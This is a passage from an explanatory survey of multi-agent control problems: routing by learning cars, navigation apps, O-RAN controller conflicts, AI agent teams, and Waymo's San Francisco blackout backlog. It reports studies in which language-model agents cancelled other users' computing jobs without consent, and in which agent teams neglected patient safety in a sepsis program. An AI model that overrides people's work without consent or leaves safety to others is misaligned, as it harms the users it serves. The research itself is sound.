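The advantage of learning cars may shrink as more cars learn. *RouteRL* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its software with simulations of Manhattan, in which learning cars arrived earlier than human drivers with every reward tested. The gap was smaller when 20% of the cars were learning than when 12.5% were. Designers also cannot count on there being any advantage. *URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built on 29 real road networks and realistic travel patterns, tested four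 leading algorithms, including MAPPO and IPPO. Even after long, resource-intensive training, these rarely outperformed the simulated human drivers.

Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2024), in *Social impact of CAVs*, found that whether a centrally controlled fleet does more harm than the same number of independent cars depends on the size of the fleet. They simulated 1,000 drivers choosing between a short, low-capacity route and a longer, higher-capacity one. An operator replaced some of the drivers with a fleet and divided it between the routes each day to minimise the fleet's total travel time. The operator optimised with perfect knowledge of what the human drivers would do, rather than using a learned policy.

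A small fleet sent all its cars down the short route, which saved the fleet time but delayed the human drivers. Once the fleet made up more than roughly 25% of the cars, both groups did better than before, and the human drivers gained more than the fleet. A large fleet loses time when its own cars delay one another, so even a selfish operator has a reason to spread them out. If the fleet included every car, its interest would be the same as the system's. The 25% threshold is specific to this pair of routes and changes with the amount of traffic and how well people choose between them.

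### Commercial navigation services

*The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens to traffic as more drivers let software pick their route. It simulates traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome using routes requested from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and three versions of TomTom (fastest, shortest and eco-friendly). The providers do not publish their algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the routing is learned.

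The researchers used satellite tracking data from private cars to estimate where people travel in the morning peak. For each service, they raised the share of cars that followed its advice from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The remaining cars took the simulator's fastest route with random errors, to imitate people who know the city imperfectly. They ran each setting ten times with a different random choice of cars, in light traffic and in traffic close to congestion.

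Route diversity here means the number of stretches of road that at least one car used. In heavy traffic, it rose by about 1% at most while adoption was low, then fell once adoption passed a threshold between 25% and 50%. Compared with no adoption, full adoption reduced it by 12% to 14% in Florence, 4% to 7% in Milan and 10% to 14% in Rome. Traffic moved onto highways and main roads, which make up about 6% of the network. Their share of carbon dioxide emissions rose from 18% to 36% in Florence, from 10% to 26% in Milan and from 26% to 34% in Rome.

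Total emissions followed a less uniform pattern. In light traffic the services mostly helped, with cuts at full adoption of 2% to 5% in Florence and 7% to 11% in Milan. Rome had mixed results, between a 4% cut and a 2% increase. In heavy traffic, emissions fell at first as adoption rose, and then the benefit levelled off or reversed:

- In Florence, the largest cut came at 70% to 80% adoption.
- In Milan, Google Maps and TomTom kept improving all the way to full adoption, where emissions were 19% to 22% lower. Bing Maps and Mapbox did best at 60% to 70% adoption, with cuts of about 12%, and then lost part of that gain.
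- In Rome, the best level of adoption ranged from 20% for Bing Maps to 70% for TomTom's eco-friendly routes. At high adoption, Bing Maps raised emissions by 9% compared with no adoption, Mapbox by 5% and Google Maps by 2%.

Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that the cities differed because the services sent cars to main roads with room to spare in Milan, but to roads that were already busy in Rome. TomTom's eco-friendly routes showed the same pattern as the others. A route that saves fuel for one car can lose that benefit when thousands of cars take it.

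In a simpler simulation on a square grid of streets, where all cars made the same journey, higher adoption reduced route diversity but emissions kept falling. When two streams of traffic crossed in the middle of the grid, the reduction in emissions levelled off, as it had in the cities. Concentrating cars on fewer routes therefore seems to cause harm where streams of traffic interfere with each other.

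The services in this study recommended routes for typical traffic and did not react to the simulated jams. The researchers think their results therefore understate the real effect, since recommendations and traffic would keep influencing each other. The results could also overstate it, because a service that detects a jam forming can send drivers around it. The early benefits partly reflect how badly the unguided drivers chose their routes, though the findings held with smaller and larger random errors.

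### Rewards that include the delay to others

Economists have long proposed solving this kind of problem by charging each traveller a toll equal to the delay they cause others. In Braess's example, a toll worth 22.5 minutes on each narrow road would lead self-interested drivers to the best traffic pattern. A designer of learned policies can instead subtract this delay from the reward, so no money has to change hands.

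Wolpert and Tumer treated tolls as a special case of a broader method, in which designers replace each agent's goal with one that serves the whole system. They applied it to software agents that route data packets through a network. The usual method, which sends each packet down the path with the lowest cost for that packet, led to costs per packet up to 32% higher than theirs. A version of their method that learned costs from experience almost always avoided Braess's paradox, although the agents it competed with had exact information.

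A closely related idea, the difference reward, has a simple formula. Write G for the system measure. The reward for agent j is

D(j) = G(everyone) − G(everyone except j).

The second term is the value of G without j, so j's choice cannot change it. Any choice that raises D(j) therefore raises G by the same amount. If G is the negative of total travel time, D(j) is the negative of j's marginal cost, which is j's own travel time plus the delay j causes others.

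When Akman and colleagues rewarded every car in Csömör for the average travel time of all traffic, that average got 7% worse. The learning cars' own trips became 23% longer, while human drivers gained 0.27%. A likely reason is that one car's choice hardly changes an average over hundreds of cars, so the car gets almost no information about whether it chose well. Subtracting what would have happened without that choice removes most of the noise from the reward.

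Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, applied a version of this reward to the network with 22 drivers. After each simulated day, they reran it once for every learning car, with that car removed, and added the change in the other drivers' travel times to the car's ordinary reward. They tested three algorithms with ten learning cars. Under the ordinary reward, travel times averaged 62 to 66 seconds for the learning cars and 64 to 70 seconds for the human drivers. With the added term, the averages fell to 57 to 59 seconds for the learning cars and 51 to 52 seconds for the human drivers, and two of the algorithms came close to the best pattern after about 100 days.

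This is a large improvement, but the selfish optimum and the system's optimum are the same in this network. The result shows that the extra term helps cars coordinate, but not whether it can resolve a real conflict of interest like Braess's. The term also differs from a true marginal cost. The researchers capped the effect on each driver at roughly one unit, so a three-second delay counts about as much as a thirty-second one. They then multiplied the term by 200, so a noticeable delay to one other driver counts as much as 200 seconds of the car's own time.

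The same researchers also tested the reward on the streets of Saint-Arnoult, a small French town, where the two optima differ. Learning cars replaced ten of the 111 drivers and trained for 300 days. Total travel time for all drivers fell from 27,494 seconds to 27,489, or 0.02%. The standard deviation of the first figure was about 16 seconds, so the gain could easily be due to chance. Six of the ten learning cars had shorter trips than under the selfish reward. Ten cars may be too few to make a measurable difference.

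All of this requires an estimate of the marginal cost. In a simulator, that takes one extra run per learning car for every combination of choices. Ten cars with two routes each have 1,024 combinations, which makes 10,240 extra runs. On a real road, nobody can repeat the same morning with one car removed, so the estimate has to come from a traffic model and is only as accurate as that model.

Braess's example gives a feel for what errors cost. Suppose drivers count their own time plus some multiple of the delay they really cause:

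| Share of the delay counted | Drivers on the shortcut | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 80 |
| Half | 2,000 | 67.5 |
| All | 500 | 64.7 |
| Double | 0 | 65 |

In this network, overestimating the marginal cost does almost no harm, but underestimating it by half leaves drivers collectively worse off than if the city had never built the shortcut. Psarou and colleagues cite earlier work on tolls which also found that underestimating the marginal cost can leave a system performing about as badly as it would with no tolls. Wolpert and Tumer point out that a routing choice also affects later traffic, so a measure of today's delays omits part of the marginal cost.

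Getting drivers to adopt considerate cars is a harder problem. Suppose half of the 4,000 drivers own cars whose reward includes the full delay they cause others, and the other half own selfish cars. The 2,000 selfish cars all take the shortcut and need 60 minutes, while the considerate cars stay on the old routes and need 75. The average is 67.5 minutes, much better than 80, but any owner of a considerate car could save almost 15 minutes by switching to selfish software. A toll avoids this because it also applies to drivers who would not choose a considerate car.

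### Data links and AI agents

When one sender takes more of a shared data link, the others get less. In the tests described earlier, the fully learned Aurora crowded out ordinary Cubic flows, and so did the partly learned Orca when the link had a small buffer.

A marginal-cost reward would help here only if the system measure reflects how the flows divide the link, which total throughput does not. A common alternative is the sum of the logarithms of the flows' throughputs, which makes each extra megabit count for more when a flow has little. On that measure, the split between Aurora and Cubic, 3.03 megabits per second to 0.32, scores about −0.03, and an even split of the same total would score 1.03. A reward based on it would penalise Aurora heavily for crowding Cubic out. But a sender observes only its own delays and losses, so it does not know how much Cubic is getting. The operator of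 the link could measure Cubic's throughput, or a designer could supply it during training in a simulator.

People have also begun to give AI agents tasks that draw on shared budgets and calendars. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a team of agents, each serving one user, with a single coordinator that served everyone, across 77 scenarios and up to five models. The agents were language models, which had been trained, but not on these particular tasks.

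In one set of scenarios, between four and sixteen researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. The score was the value of the finished work as a share of the best achievable. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator scored 64%, a team whose agents could message each other scored 30%, and a team without messages scored 7%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32%, 12% and 2%. Teams also did worse than the coordinator at merging software changes before a deadline and at making group bookings, where the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often.

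Greed explains only part of this. In the computing scenarios many agents did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Teams also used much of the budget on jobs they never finished. Agents running some other models were aggressive, and cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Those runs usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without interference. The interference may therefore have been useful in terms of total value, but probably not to the users whose jobs were cancelled.

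The comparison favours the coordinator, because it reads every request, while each team member starts with only one. A fourth set of scenarios, in a fully booked clinic, suggests that missing information explains only part of the gap. Each urgent patient's agent had to find an appointment and rebook whoever lost theirs. When patients gave their details over several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded 70% of the time and the coordinator 85%. In 80% of the teams' failures, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end, but the patient still had no appointment.

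The remedies that worked were specific to each setting. In the clinic, firmer instructions about booking raised the Opus 5 teams' success across all scenarios from 71% to 95%. The coordinator, which did not receive those instructions, succeeded in 84%. For group bookings, Paliskara and colleagues reran episodes in which Opus 5 teams had failed. When the booking software blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the reruns succeeded, compared with 46% when the teams tried again with no changes.

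For the computing budget, the researchers added a lead agent that had no jobs of its own and ranked everyone's work by value. With four or eight users, these teams did better than the coordinator. The lead weighed each job against the work it would displace, which is roughly the behaviour a marginal-cost reward encourages. With sixteen users, the lead no longer closed the gap. Paliskara and colleagues also note that a lead may not be available where people's agents simply meet on a shared system.

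## Controllers with different goals acting on the same system

The cars, data flows and AI agents described above mostly competed for the same thing, such as a fast road or time on a computer. Controllers can also undo each other's work because their designers gave them different goals. Mobile phone networks are a well-studied example because operators can now run control programs from several companies on the same equipment.

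### Control applications in mobile networks

A mobile network divides its territory into cells, and antennas at a base station serve the phones in each cell. The base stations and the software that runs them make up the radio access network. Manufacturers used to sell much of this as closed equipment. The open radio access network, or O-RAN, is an architecture that splits the base station into parts with open interfaces, so an operator can combine hardware and software from different suppliers. The O-RAN Alliance, a consortium of operators, manufacturers and researchers, writes the specifications.

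O-RAN also adds two platforms for control applications. One hosts fast applications, called xApps, which act on time scales from 10 milliseconds to a second, and the other hosts slower ones, called rApps. An application reads measurements, such as how full each cell is, and changes settings, such as a cell's transmission power. Some applications follow hand-written rules and others are learned policies.

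*Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (Wadud, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 50 companies building commercial applications. It traces conflicts between controllers back to 4G networks, where automatic tuning functions could already overwrite one another's settings. O-RAN still gives applications no way to understand each other's goals, according to *Large-scale wireless network management via Open-RAN Tandem Apps* (Kryszkiewicz, Kułacz and colleagues, 2026).

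### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

In a direct conflict, two applications set the same parameter to different values. One might reserve 10 of a cell's 50 blocks of spectrum for video users while another reserves 30.

In an indirect conflict, the applications set different parameters that affect the same behaviour. A handover moves a phone to a neighbouring cell once that cell's signal has been stronger by a certain margin for a certain time. *ACCoRD* (Adamczyk and Kliks, 2026) simulates a handover optimiser that sets the margin and the waiting time, running alongside a load balancer that adds an offset to a cell's signal to steer phones away from busy cells. Both applications shift the point at which a phone changes cells.

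In an implicit conflict, one application harms another's goal through a side effect that is not apparent from the settings. For example, an energy-saving application might lower the power of one cell and leave phones at its edge switching repeatedly between neighbouring cells, which the handover optimiser is meant to prevent.

The difference between indirect and implicit conflicts is unclear, which *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) blames on the official definitions. In *PACIFISTA*, Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) distinguish the two by whether anyone can observe how the parameters depend on each other. On that reading, an implicit conflict becomes an indirect one as soon as an engineer traces the dependence.

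An operator can find possible direct conflicts before deployment by comparing the parameters each application controls. Indirect conflicts are harder to find, because someone has to know which settings affect which measurements. Without that knowledge, these conflicts appear only after both applications have acted, according to *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case* (2024). Implicit conflicts often take a long period of monitoring to find.

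### A cell that keeps switching on and off

Suppose cell A provides extra capacity and can be switched off, while cell B provides basic coverage and must stay on. The cells have equal capacity, and every phone can use either one. Demand is steady at 76% of one cell's capacity. An energy saver switches A off when A's load is below 40%. A load balancer spreads phones evenly over the active cells and switches A back on when B's load is above 70%.

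| Step | What happens | Load on A | Load on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starting point | 46% | 30% |
| 1 | Load balancer evens out the cells | 38% | 38% |
| 2 | Energy saver switches A off | asleep | 76% |
| 3 | Load balancer wakes A and evens out the cells | 38% | 38% |
| 4 | Energy saver switches A off | asleep | 76% |

The cycle continues as long as demand stays the same. If the energy saver acted alone, it would switch A off once the loads were even and leave it off, and B could carry the whole load. If the load balancer acted alone, both cells would stay on. Either arrangement serves every phone, but each triggers the other controller's rule.

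The thresholds cause this cycle. If total demand is D percent of one cell's capacity, A carries D/2 when both cells are on, so the energy saver puts A to sleep whenever D is below 80. With A asleep, B carries D, so the load balancer wakes A whenever D is above 70. When D is between 70 and 80, the network never settles. Engineers can prevent this by making the wake threshold at least twice the sleep threshold, but that means either saving less energy or letting B run fuller. They also need to know both thresholds, which may belong to different companies.

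The necessary gap between the thresholds depends on the number of cells. With n equal cells sharing the load, the wake threshold must be at least n/(n − 1) times the sleep threshold. For five cells and a sleep threshold of 40%, the wake threshold must be at least 50%, so 70% is safe. A trial in a district with five overlapping cells would therefore not reveal that the same pair of applications cycles where only two cells overlap.

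Delays can cause cycling even when the thresholds are far enough apart. Suppose the sleep threshold is 30%, the wake threshold is 70% and demand is 90%. Both cells should stay on, at 45% each. But if the energy saver uses A's average load over the past ten minutes, that average is only 4.5% one minute after A wakes, because the other nine minutes were zeros. The energy saver then switches A off again. If A keeps alternating minute by minute, its average never rises above about 22.5%, which is below the sleep threshold, so the cycle continues.

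A timer that blocks changes for seven minutes after each switch would stop this cycle, because the average would have risen to 31.5% by then, but it would only slow the cycle that the thresholds caused. If each application acts after one minute, A switches off 720 times a day. A 15-minute timer reduces that to 48, but every switch still moves phones between cells. *ONDT* (2026) describes a simulated, partly learned energy saver that waits for stable readings before it switches a cell on or off. It saved about 35% of the energy, but the share of users with too little throughput rose by three to four percentage points.

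Ko, Jeong and Hong (2026), in *State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications*, study a version in which the load balancer only moves phones between cells. Their earlier work showed that simple rules can still alternate forever even when a workable setting exists. In new simulations of a network that enforced a minimum time between changes, they compared a rule-based pair of applications with a pair trained together by reinforcement learning. They counted how often a cell that had switched off came back on almost as soon as the minimum time allowed. At similar levels of service, this happened after 67% to 89% of switch-offs with the rules and 25% to 41% with the learned policies.

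The learned policies worked less reliably when paired with policies they had not trained with. Ko and colleagues combined energy savers and load balancers from separate training runs into 20 pairs. Ten pairs broke the limit on poor service, although every application had trained for the same network and traffic. The energy saver has an input that sets how much weight it gives to service relative to energy. Adjusting this input from live measurements brought all 20 pairs to within half a percentage point of the target. When the two applications had trained under different amounts of traffic, the same adjustment worked for 18 of 20 pairs in one combination and 12 of 20 in the other.

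Designers can also plan the two applications as a unit. Kryszkiewicz and colleagues designed a pair by hand, in which a fast application uses thresholds to switch cells on and off and a slower one adjusts those thresholds. If too many users fall short of the speed they request and cells are repeatedly switching on and off, the slower application lowers the sleep threshold. In a simulation of 60 cells based on Deutsche Telekom data, letting the share of underserved users rise from 9.3% to 13.1% cut power use by 28%. However, the researchers expect that such pairs will have to come from a single company, which would defeat part of O-RAN's purpose.

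### How much conflicting applications cost

Brach del Prever and colleagues measured a direct conflict on Colosseum, a wireless network emulator, with one base station and six users. A throughput maximiser and an energy saver both decided how many of 50 blocks of spectrum to give a group of broadband users. The maximiser alone delivered a median of about 4 megabits per second, and the energy saver alone kept the allocation to about five blocks. When both ran, the allocation oscillated, throughput was about 50% lower than with the maximiser alone, and the group used more spectrum than with the energy saver alone. Elsewhere the paper reports a throughput loss of about 32% for the same pair, and 16% for two applications with more similar settings.

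These figures probably overstate the loss caused by the conflict itself. A steady allocation halfway between the two goals would also deliver less than the maximiser alone, but the experiment did not test one. The applications were hand-designed stand-ins. Every quarter of a second they drew a random allocation around a fixed average, so they overwrote each other without reacting to each other. Three applications trained by reinforcement learning towards a shared goal showed little conflict.

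Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, used real phones and radio signals at a test centre near Washington, DC. Every ten seconds, two hand-designed applications divided one cell's spectrum between a priority group and a regular group of phones. One application favoured the priority group according to how many phones it had, and the other always split the spectrum evenly. With one phone in each group, both formulas gave an even split, so there was no conflict. When a second phone joined the priority group, the first application's formula gave that group 58%, while the other still gave it 50%.

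After that, download speeds fluctuated in all ten runs without conflict management. The standard deviation of a phone's speed averaged 2.96 megabits per second, compared with 0.65 in ten runs where a priority rule settled the conflict. Average speed was 14.2 megabits per second without the rule and 15.1 with it, but the averages of individual runs ranged from 10.7 to 17.6, so that difference could easily be chance. The measurable harm was instability, which an operator tracking only average speed would have missed.

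Some of this can be predicted by testing each application alone. In a direct conflict the latest command takes effect, so an application that acts every 2 seconds controls the setting about five sixths of the time against one that acts every 10. Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, combined the records of two applications tested alone, weighting each by its share of control. The predicted spread of throughput closely matched the spread measured when both ran. They warn that the method may become less accurate when applications react strongly to each other. It also predicts how often each setting occurs but not how often the setting changes. For the cell in the example above, it could correctly predict that A sleeps half the time without showing that it switches off 720 times a day.

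### Priority rules and their limits

The rule in the phone test is typical of existing conflict resolution. All commands pass through a detector, which checks whether two active commands target the same setting. If they do, a resolver applies the command from the application the operator ranked higher and rejects the other. Some versions also temporarily block the application whose command was rejected from issuing more.

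A ranking can do more harm than having no rule. Adamczyk and Kliks simulated their handover optimiser and load balancer across eight base stations, with 36 random placements of users for each level of traffic. They scored each method by a penalty that adds up blocked calls, dropped connections and, with one eighth of the weight, needless handovers back and forth between cells. Lower is better:

| Method | 57 users | 76 users | 100 users |
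|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict management | 303 | 424 | 583 |
| Priority to load balancer | 330 | 449 | 603 |
| Priority to handover optimiser | 292 | 413 | 569 |
| Learned resolver | 298 | 403 | 550 |

Ranking the load balancer first was worse than doing nothing at every level of traffic. The right ranking also depends on what the operator values. *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC* (2023) reports an earlier simulation with the same two types of application, in which giving the load balancer priority cut blocked calls by more than 7% but made most other measures worse. Giving the handover optimiser priority cut handovers by more than 7%, but then the load balancer could not relieve full cells.

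The learned resolver in the table is a neural network that can accept, reject or slightly change each command. It did best with medium and heavy traffic, but beat the better ranking by only about 3%. In a run the researchers examined closely, it rejected every conflicting command in nearly 64% of conflicts. Much of its advantage may therefore come from making the applications act less often, which also blocks some useful changes.

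Priority rules also work only if the detector can recognise the conflict. Two commands for the same setting are easy to match, and engineers can list known links between different settings, but implicit conflicts are not on any such list. Operators can watch for falling performance instead, but by then users have already felt the effect. Belter and Głąbowski note that existing methods may simply undo changes after performance drops, and they propose tracking the assumptions behind each accepted decision. Other researchers propose first testing decisions in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network. Wadud and colleagues reviewed 106 papers and found few end-to-end tests of implicit conflicts and little work on checking whether a resolution had helped.

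### Teams of AI agents with a shared goal

A team of AI agents can fail even when the agents' goals don't conflict. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues) reported that teams of language-model agents could behave less safely than a single agent running on the same model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why, using five Claude models from Anthropic.

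In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test set had sepsis, and treating 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, would bring the average cost to about $1,445. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a project manager divided it into eight modules and gave each to a separate coder. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

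The teams' programs caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 1 with Sonnet 4.6 and 5 with Opus 4.1. In another task, the agents built a news recommender that had to attract views while avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17, so a model's result on one task did little to predict its result on the other. With Opus 4.1, teams writing consulting proposals also scored lower on ethics than a single agent did. Most other models showed smaller gaps.

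Safety and cost conflicted by design, so a team that missed more sepsis cases generally also spent less. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's choice as the standard, so the gap between a team and the single agent reflects a different trade-off rather than a lack of skill. Their standard is reasonable here because the instructions said that a missed case is fatal.

The researchers attribute much of the gap between single agents and teams to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. A language model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, all three behaviours were less common in teams. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, and the difference fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted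 for these behaviours. The analysis is correlational, and the model that read the transcripts knew how each run had ended, which may have influenced its judgements even though it had to quote evidence. In the recommender task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

When numerical controllers such as the energy saver and the load balancer push the same cell in opposite directions, the conflict is visible as oscillation. In the sepsis teams, no coder undid another's work, so there was no conflicting command for a priority rule to reject. Each coder finished a module, but often nobody dealt with what the whole program did to patients.

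Most of the obvious remedies did not reliably help, including having agents review each other's code, even with instructions to look for safety problems, and telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better, but the benefit varied across models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the project manager. With both, the sepsis teams matched the level of a single agent, and the recommender teams came within a few points of it for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

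## Many copies of one policy reacting at the same moment

Separate controllers that share a policy, an input or both tend to act alike at the same time, which is called correlated behaviour. Thermostats that all come on at 6 a.m. are an example. If a company installs the same policy in hundreds of cars, one event can trigger the same action in all of them. That action may be harmless or even cautious in one car and still overload the system when the whole fleet takes it. This can happen even when the controllers have the same goals and aren't competing.

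Suppose each of 800 cars needs a person's help 1% of the time. If the cars need help independently, about 8 need it at any moment, with a standard deviation of about 2.8, so 20 staff would almost always be enough. Now write n for the number of cars, p for the share of time each needs help, and ρ for the correlation between any two cars. The variance of the number needing help at once is

np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

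With a correlation of only 0.05, the average is still 8, but the standard deviation rises to about 18, and 20 staff would often be too few. A correlation that small is hard to detect by watching a few cars and impossible to detect by testing one.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had hundreds of driverless cars in the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff and wait for an answer before going. That day, a surge in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited at intersections, which added to the congestion.

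Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi services. The city replied in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Some signals are already dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable problems |
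| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual level |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up the recall |
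| 6 to 8 p.m. | Reports of incidents involving driverless cars peak |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the blackout area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the other cases, people had to retrieve it. A hearing summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure counts stops, and one car could stop several times.

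Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all 1,593 long stops had happened at dark signals, more than three quarters of the crossings would have involved no long wait. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. The cars would have scored well on the share of signals they crossed safely.

SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 involved more than one car. In seven, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. The true numbers are probably higher, because city staff put their ordinary duties ahead of recording incidents.

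At the hearing, Waymo said the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the hotline that emergency services use to get a car moved. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. The backlog therefore slowed the removal of cars that were already in the way.

Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dead signals, and says its own delays contributed. That is plausible, since losing so many traffic lights would have jammed the streets even without robotaxis. The city concedes that the effects of the stranded cars are hard to separate from those of the outage. The total delay the cars caused is therefore unknown, although individual cases such as the ambulance are clear.

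### How a backlog forms

In a hypothetical example, a company has 800 cars in a city, and its staff can answer 300 requests for help an hour. On an ordinary day each car sends one request every ten hours, or 80 an hour across the fleet, so there is practically no wait.

In a blackout, each car sends staff one request an hour. Staff now receive 800 requests an hour, ten times as many as before, but can answer only 300, so the backlog grows by 500 an hour. After one hour, a new request waits 500/300 hours, or 100 minutes, which is longer than most taxi rides. Before the blackout, requests didn't have to wait.

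This calculation assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate, although a car that is already waiting doesn't ask again. If only moving cars ask, the backlog after t hours is 500 × (1 − e^(−t)). That gives about 316 cars after one hour and a wait of 63 minutes. The backlog levels off at 500 of the 800 cars, when the 300 still moving make requests as fast as staff can answer them. Congestion can add requests, because a car stuck behind a waiting one may also need help.

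The size of the fleet matters as much as the policy. With the same staff and the same blackout, a fleet of 200 cars would make 200 requests an hour and no backlog would form. This matches Waymo's explanation that it introduced the confirmation rules out of caution during early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

Stopping the service does not clear the queue immediately. If no new requests arrived after the first hour, staff would still need 100 minutes to clear a backlog of 500. A similar backlog may explain why reports in San Francisco peaked after Waymo suspended rides. But cars returning to a depot also had to cross dark signals, and people may not report a blocked street right away.

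Waymo has not published how many requests its staff could handle that evening. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If all 829 cars in the blackout area had sent requests at once and all 70 agents had worked only on San Francisco, each agent would have had about 12 requests.

### What outside experts criticised

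Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and said the company should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. He is probably right about the timing, but it is less clear that the failure was only operational, because Waymo designed the cars to depend on answers from staff who could not always respond promptly.

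Too few staff may not fully explain the delays. Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025) report in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* that a Waymo spokesperson said the outage's effect on local connectivity had also delayed confirmations. Smith speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the cars may have rejected the advice they received, or that the company had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. A poor system could make delays much longer than the staff shortage alone would.

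Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests in order of arrival then wastes time, because the car that asked for help first may be unable to move until staff have freed one that asked much later. He suggests that these blockages are hard to manage if a company treats each car as independent.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell that drivers will go around one stalled Waymo, but a few stacked up together look dangerous. The harm therefore grows faster than the number of stalled cars, and identical cars are especially likely to stall together at busy intersections.

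### How much of the behaviour was learned

Waymo's cars rely heavily on learned policies. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes driving software powered by a foundation model, a large trained model that serves several purposes. A slide in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) lists driving actions among that model's outputs.

The confirmation rule seems to have been designed rather than learned. Waymo says it established the rule as a protocol, and Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the cars are programmed to request a check at dark signals. A learned model may still have judged when a situation was uncertain enough to ask about. Given these accounts, the blackout is weak evidence about the dangers of training. It better illustrates the effect of copying one rule across a fleet, since entirely hand-designed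 cars with the same rule could have formed the same queue.

### What changed afterwards

Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in cars' requests to remote staff about dark traffic signals, so it can react sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's director of product management said that cars in a regionwide outage no longer need to contact remote staff at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

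In the invented example, staff would keep up if such a message prevented at least 62.5% of the blackout requests. The message works quickly because all the cars run the same policy, so it changes how all of them behave. For the same reason, a mistaken message could lead every car in the region to cross intersections with too little caution.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether the changes are sufficient. Waymo at first withheld the number of stops as a trade secret, then released it three weeks later. The SFCTA reports that at the hearing the company still declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic. The city has asked regulators to require emergency plans that scale with a company's fleet.

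In May 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) asked Waymo for more information about protecting riders during disruptions, and in August it approved the company's expansion. San Diego's transit operator had objected, citing the blackout. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) held that this objection fell outside the review because the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether the cars can operate safely on public roads.

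### Fireworks and floods

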